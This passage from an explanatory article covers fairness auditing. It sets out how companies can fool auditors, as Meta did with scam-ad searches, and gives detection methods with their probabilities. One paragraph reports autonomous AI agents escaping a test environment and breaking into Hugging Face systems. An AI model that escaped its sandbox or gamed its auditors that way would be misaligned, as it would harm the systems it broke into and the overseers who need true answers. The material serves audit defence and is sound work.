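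Those results don't carry over directly to post-processing. If a company reverses a decision after the model has produced its score, the reversal doesn't change the hidden layers. An auditor would have to compare the score with the reported decision, or the reported decision with the one the user received.

No published study appears to have run the distribution tests on all four repair methods. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues applied all four but checked the answers only against true labels, while Lafargue and colleagues ran the tests on their own attacks. The claim that the tests can detect these methods therefore rests on the derivation of the smallest possible change, which is 4% of the records in the example. Both teams have published their code, so other researchers could combine the experiments to measure how often the tests detect such a change.

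## How an auditor gets answers it can trust

An auditor can't detect tampering by comparing an audit file with a reference if the company has altered both in the same way. The auditor therefore needs some evidence from a source that the company either can't alter or can't tailor to the audit.

### When a provider knows what regulators look for

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators used it to check how well Meta was dealing with scam ads, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked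 fraudulent.

Meta's teams wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 ads, and none in the final four days. Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

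Stone is right that users benefited from the deletions. Unlike audit-only post-processing, the deletions removed the ads for users as well as regulators. But clean search results are good evidence about the whole platform only if the searches are a fair sample of it, and Meta had chosen these searches because regulators might use them. Similarly, the company with 1,000 applicants could give real offers to four rejected people in an audit set of 100 and to no other rejected applicants. Every answer it gave the auditor would be true, but the ratio among all applicants would barely change.

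On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The reported objections concern Meta's risk assessment, detection of fake accounts and tools for reporting scams, not the Ad Library searches.

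### Decision logs

A supervisory authority that obtains the company's decision log can find all 40 reversals if the log is complete and true. The authority can make later tampering easier to detect by having the company submit a digest of the log every day. A digest is a short code computed from the whole log, and it changes if anyone edits an entry. But the authority can't tell from a digest whether the entries were true when the company wrote them. To check that, it needs evidence from outside the company, such as the letters applicants received.

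An auditor without legal powers may have to accept whatever access the company offers. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

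### A second source

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that an auditor with only one source can't detect a careful manipulation. They have since revised the paper around their Two-Source Audit Model. They consider a company that provides a special interface for audit queries and knows which metric the auditor will compute. For the audit to be useful, some set of answers must pass, since otherwise every company would fail. The company can return such a set, and the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

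Goyal and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments on swapped responses. Detectors given only a model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, even with up to 1,400 queries per model.

The second source can be the interface that ordinary users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's public interface and its official research interface. Private labels, which the auditor collects and keeps secret, also count as a second source, but they show the correct answers rather than the answers users received.

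The two sources rarely match exactly. A hiring company's audit interface might have a field for gender, for example, while its public job portal accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess gender from the applicant's first name, and wrong guesses create mismatches even if the company is honest. Let p be the accuracy of this matching and γ (gamma) the share of answers the company has altered. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the chance of a mismatch for each person checked in both sources as

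γ · p + (1 − γ) · (1 − p)

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matches correctly, and the second covers honest answers that it matches wrongly. The example rule guesses gender from the last letter of the name and is right for 94.2% of French names, so an honest company would produce mismatches for 5.8% of people, or about seven in 127 cross-checks. It would produce more than 12 in only about 3% of audits, so the auditor can treat a count above 12 as evidence of manipulation.

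If the company has altered 4% of its answers, as in the example of 40 reversals among 1,000 applicants, the mismatch rate rises to 9.3%. The auditor then has about a 41% chance of finding more than 12 mismatches. With perfect matching, a single mismatch would reveal the manipulation, and an auditor making 127 checks would find one 99% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on census data, using a model whose disparate impact ratio was 0.24. The simulated company had to alter answers about women at a rate of 32% to raise the ratio to 0.80. The auditor had 750 queries. Cross-checking 127 of them gave a 70% chance of detection. Cross-checking about 340 raised that chance to 100% but made the auditor's estimate of the ratio less precise. The researchers' formula gives nearly 100% for 127 checks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

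The method assumes the company doesn't recognise the auditor among its ordinary users. Auditors can make recognition less likely by changing their internet addresses and imitating normal behaviour. They also have to measure the accuracy of the matching independently, for instance with census data. If the company could persuade the auditor that the name rule was right only 90.7% of the time, a mismatch rate of 9.3% would look like matching error. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators guarantee auditors access to public interfaces as well as audit interfaces, and never let companies supply the information used to calibrate the matching.

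### Check queries

An auditor can also put a second source inside the audit itself, by including k people whose real decisions it already knows. If the company alters m of its n answers and fails to recognise each of these check queries with probability q, the formula from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the chance of catching it as

1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ

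Each check query exposes the company with probability q · m/n and finds nothing with probability 1 − q · m/n. If 4% of answers are altered, 50 unrecognised check queries give an 87% chance of detection, and it takes 74 to reach 95%.

When a company has less bias to hide, it reverses fewer answers, and the auditor needs many more check queries to find one. Hiding half the gap between languages in the hate speech classifier took only seven reversals among 18,225 answers. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor would need about 7,800 check queries that the company did not recognise as checks.

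q depends on how the auditor designs the audit. If the check queries describe recent applicants and all the others describe imaginary people, the company can identify the checks by searching its own log, answer them truthfully, and alter the rest, which makes q zero. The auditor can prevent this by drawing every query from real applicants and obtaining decision letters from a random few of them.

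An auditor can instead try to measure the gap correctly despite false answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove guarantees for an auditor that compares people across groups, provided the probability of corruption stays below one half for each comparison. A company that alters only 4% of answers may still violate this condition if it gives the same false answer about the same person every time, because the probability for that person is then 1.

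### Hiding which answers count

A company that knows which people are in the audit set can pass the audit by altering only its answers for them. Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the company answers for a much larger set of people than the auditor will check, without learning which answers the auditor will read.

The company and the auditor first agree on this larger group, the candidate set. Either side can propose people, and the other can ask for additions or deletions. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a digest of the table. The digest commits the company to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws an audit set at random from the candidates, retrieves the answers for those people and calculates the gap as usual.

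The retrieval step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading one entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. In a simplified version, suppose the table contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the second. It sends the list 0, 1, 0, 0 with every number encrypted. The company multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds the results:

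1 · 0 + 0 · 1 + 1 · 0 + 1 · 0 = 0

The total is the second answer. The encryption lets the company do this arithmetic without decrypting anything, so the company doesn't learn what the auditor asked for or what the auditor received. A separate proof lets the auditor check that the company used the table it had committed to.

Suppose a dishonest company is audited on a random sample of 1,000 from 10,000 candidates, who have the same proportions as the 1,000 applicants. The auditor accepts a demographic parity gap of up to 0.10. If the company knew which 1,000 answers the auditor would read, it could pass by altering 40 of them. Because it doesn't know, it has to reduce the gap among all 10,000. Altering 400 answers brings that gap to 0.10, but the gap in the sample would still exceed 0.10 about half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the company must alter about 600 answers, which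 brings the gap among all the candidates to about 0.05.

The extra safety margin makes detection more likely, but the larger number of candidates alone does not. Altering 400 answers out of 10,000 is still 4%, so 50 unrecognised check queries would catch the company 87% of the time. If it alters 600 answers, or 6%, the chance of detection rises to 95%.

Godinot and colleagues prove that a company passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters this many answers in the right direction, rounded up:

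(g − ε + √(2 · ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

Here g is the original gap among the candidates, ε is the auditor's tolerance, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. The square root is the safety margin. The paper describes the result as a lower bound on the effort of manipulation, but the theorem shows only that altering this many answers is enough, and the company may need to alter fewer. In the example, the formula gives a margin of about 0.15 for a 95% chance of passing. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, so the theorem can't guarantee that chance of success however many answers the company alters, even though altering about 600 would be enough.

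This matters for interpreting their experiments. They trained models on data about credit card defaults, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech, and made each candidate set twice as large as the audit set. The company wanted to hide half its gap and have an 80% chance of passing. They then calculated the number of alterations and the chance of detection from their formulas. These are five of the seven settings, with 50 check queries:

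| Data and groups | Alterations, known audit set | Alterations, hidden audit set | Detection, known audit set | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The figures assume that the company fails to recognise 80% of the check queries. In all seven settings the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the company is assumed to erase its entire gap instead of half. This doubles the share of altered answers, which is why the chance of detection nearly doubles where it was low. A company that worked out its chances directly, as in the example with 10,000 candidates, could often stop before erasing the whole gap, so hiding the audit set probably helps less than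 the table suggests.

The cryptography itself takes little time or data. For a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million one-bit yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data. For a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude the preparation, when the company has to run its model on every candidate and compute the digest. The company doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which may make companies with trade secrets more willing to accept the method.

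The protocol works only if a regulator can require the company to take part and the candidate set represents the people the company actually deals with. The company knows who the candidates are, so it can still treat them better than everyone else, as Meta's staff did with the ads that regulators were likely to find. Hiding the audit set doesn't help the auditor detect false answers, so the auditor still needs check queries. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design, in which the auditor sends encrypted queries directly to a model the company has committed to. This would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but running a model on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

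### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could publish a digest of its model and attach to each decision a proof that this model produced it from the applicant's data. Applicants and auditors could check the proofs without seeing the model. If that model uses a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the company can't prove that the model produced an offer for a member of B who scored 0.47, so lowering B's cut-off only for the auditor would fail.

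Godinot and colleagues review several systems of this kind. One, from 2023, proves that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness condition. Another, from 2024, allows audits without revealing the model or the data. A third, from 2025, certifies fairness on the data a system receives while in use. This third system comes closest to solving the problem of audit-only post-processing because it covers the decisions users receive, not just a test set.

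The proof has to cover every step up to the final decision. If it covers only the score, the company can prove that someone scored 0.47 and then report any decision it likes. Someone also has to check that the decisions users receive come with valid proofs for the same model that the auditor examined. A proof about a calculation also doesn't show that its input data describe real people.

These systems usually need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing power. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs. Another option is to run the audit on secure hardware that protects the calculation from interference, but then the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

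### After the audit

Even if every answer in an audit is true, the company can change its model the next day. The worst case that Verma and colleagues study, in which the company keeps its decisions only for the people the auditor checked, follows from a general bound. Whichever people the auditor chooses, the demographic parity gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / s_max

N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checks, and s_max is the size of the larger group. In the example, N is 420 and s_max is 600, so an audit of 100 people leaves room for the gap to grow by at least 0.53, from 0.20 to 0.73. The bound assumes the company can deploy any rule.

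The bound is exact when the groups are the same size. In the example, the auditor does best by checking 100 of the selected members of B, because reversing one of those decisions moves the gap by 1/400, compared with 1/600 for a member of A. The company can still widen the gap by 300 / 600 + 20 / 400 = 0.55. But this audit set contains nobody from A, so the auditor couldn't use it to measure the gap. A representative sample of 60 people from A and 40 from B would measure the gap but protect only about 42 of the 420 decisions, so the company could still widen it by 0.72.

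Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor that must choose a set whose gap is close to the true gap. If the auditor checks 50 people from each group and the size of the gap must be within 0.05 of the true value, their formula gives a minimum growth of about 0.60.

An auditor that returns later could easily detect a change this large. To widen the gap by 0.53, the company must reverse at least 260 of the 900 decisions it was free to change. Rejecting all 120 selected members of B would widen it by 0.30, and selecting 140 rejected members of A would add the rest. If the auditor learned the new decisions for just five of those 900 people, chosen at random, its chance of finding a reversal would be at least about 82%. To recognize a reversal, the auditor needs to know what the certified model would have decided, so it should keep a copy of the model or have the company commit to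 one during the audit.

A reversal found this way doesn't prove bad faith, because companies also have ordinary reasons to update their models. A thorough audit can take months, and a lender might replace a simple model during that time if markets become volatile. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that an earlier method of preventing manipulation after an audit holds the company to so many of its answers that it can hardly change the model. They propose approving some updates in advance.

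In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the company tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to. The auditor uses the current model's answers to estimate the gap, then searches the class for models that would have the same gap. The weaker version of the task is to find one such model, and the stronger version is to find all of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible for any finite class of models. The stronger version is impossible for classes with infinite VC dimension, which can fit any pattern of answers on arbitrarily large sets of people. The unrestricted company that Verma and colleagues study has this freedom.

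The framework assumes that the company answers honestly during the audit and later chooses a model from the class it declared. An honest company can use it to identify safe updates, but the auditor still needs user-side observations to find out which model the company adopted.

Preserving one metric also doesn't necessarily preserve the others. Suppose the company has actually deployed cut-offs of 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, which give selection rates of 0.50 and 0.40. When vacancies fall, it raises A's cut-off to 0.55, which reduces A's rate to 0.45. If it also raises B's cut-off until B's rate is 0.35, the gap stays at 0.10, but the disparate impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.78. An auditor who had certified the gap could approve this update, but one who had certified that the ratio met the four-fifths threshold would have to reject it.
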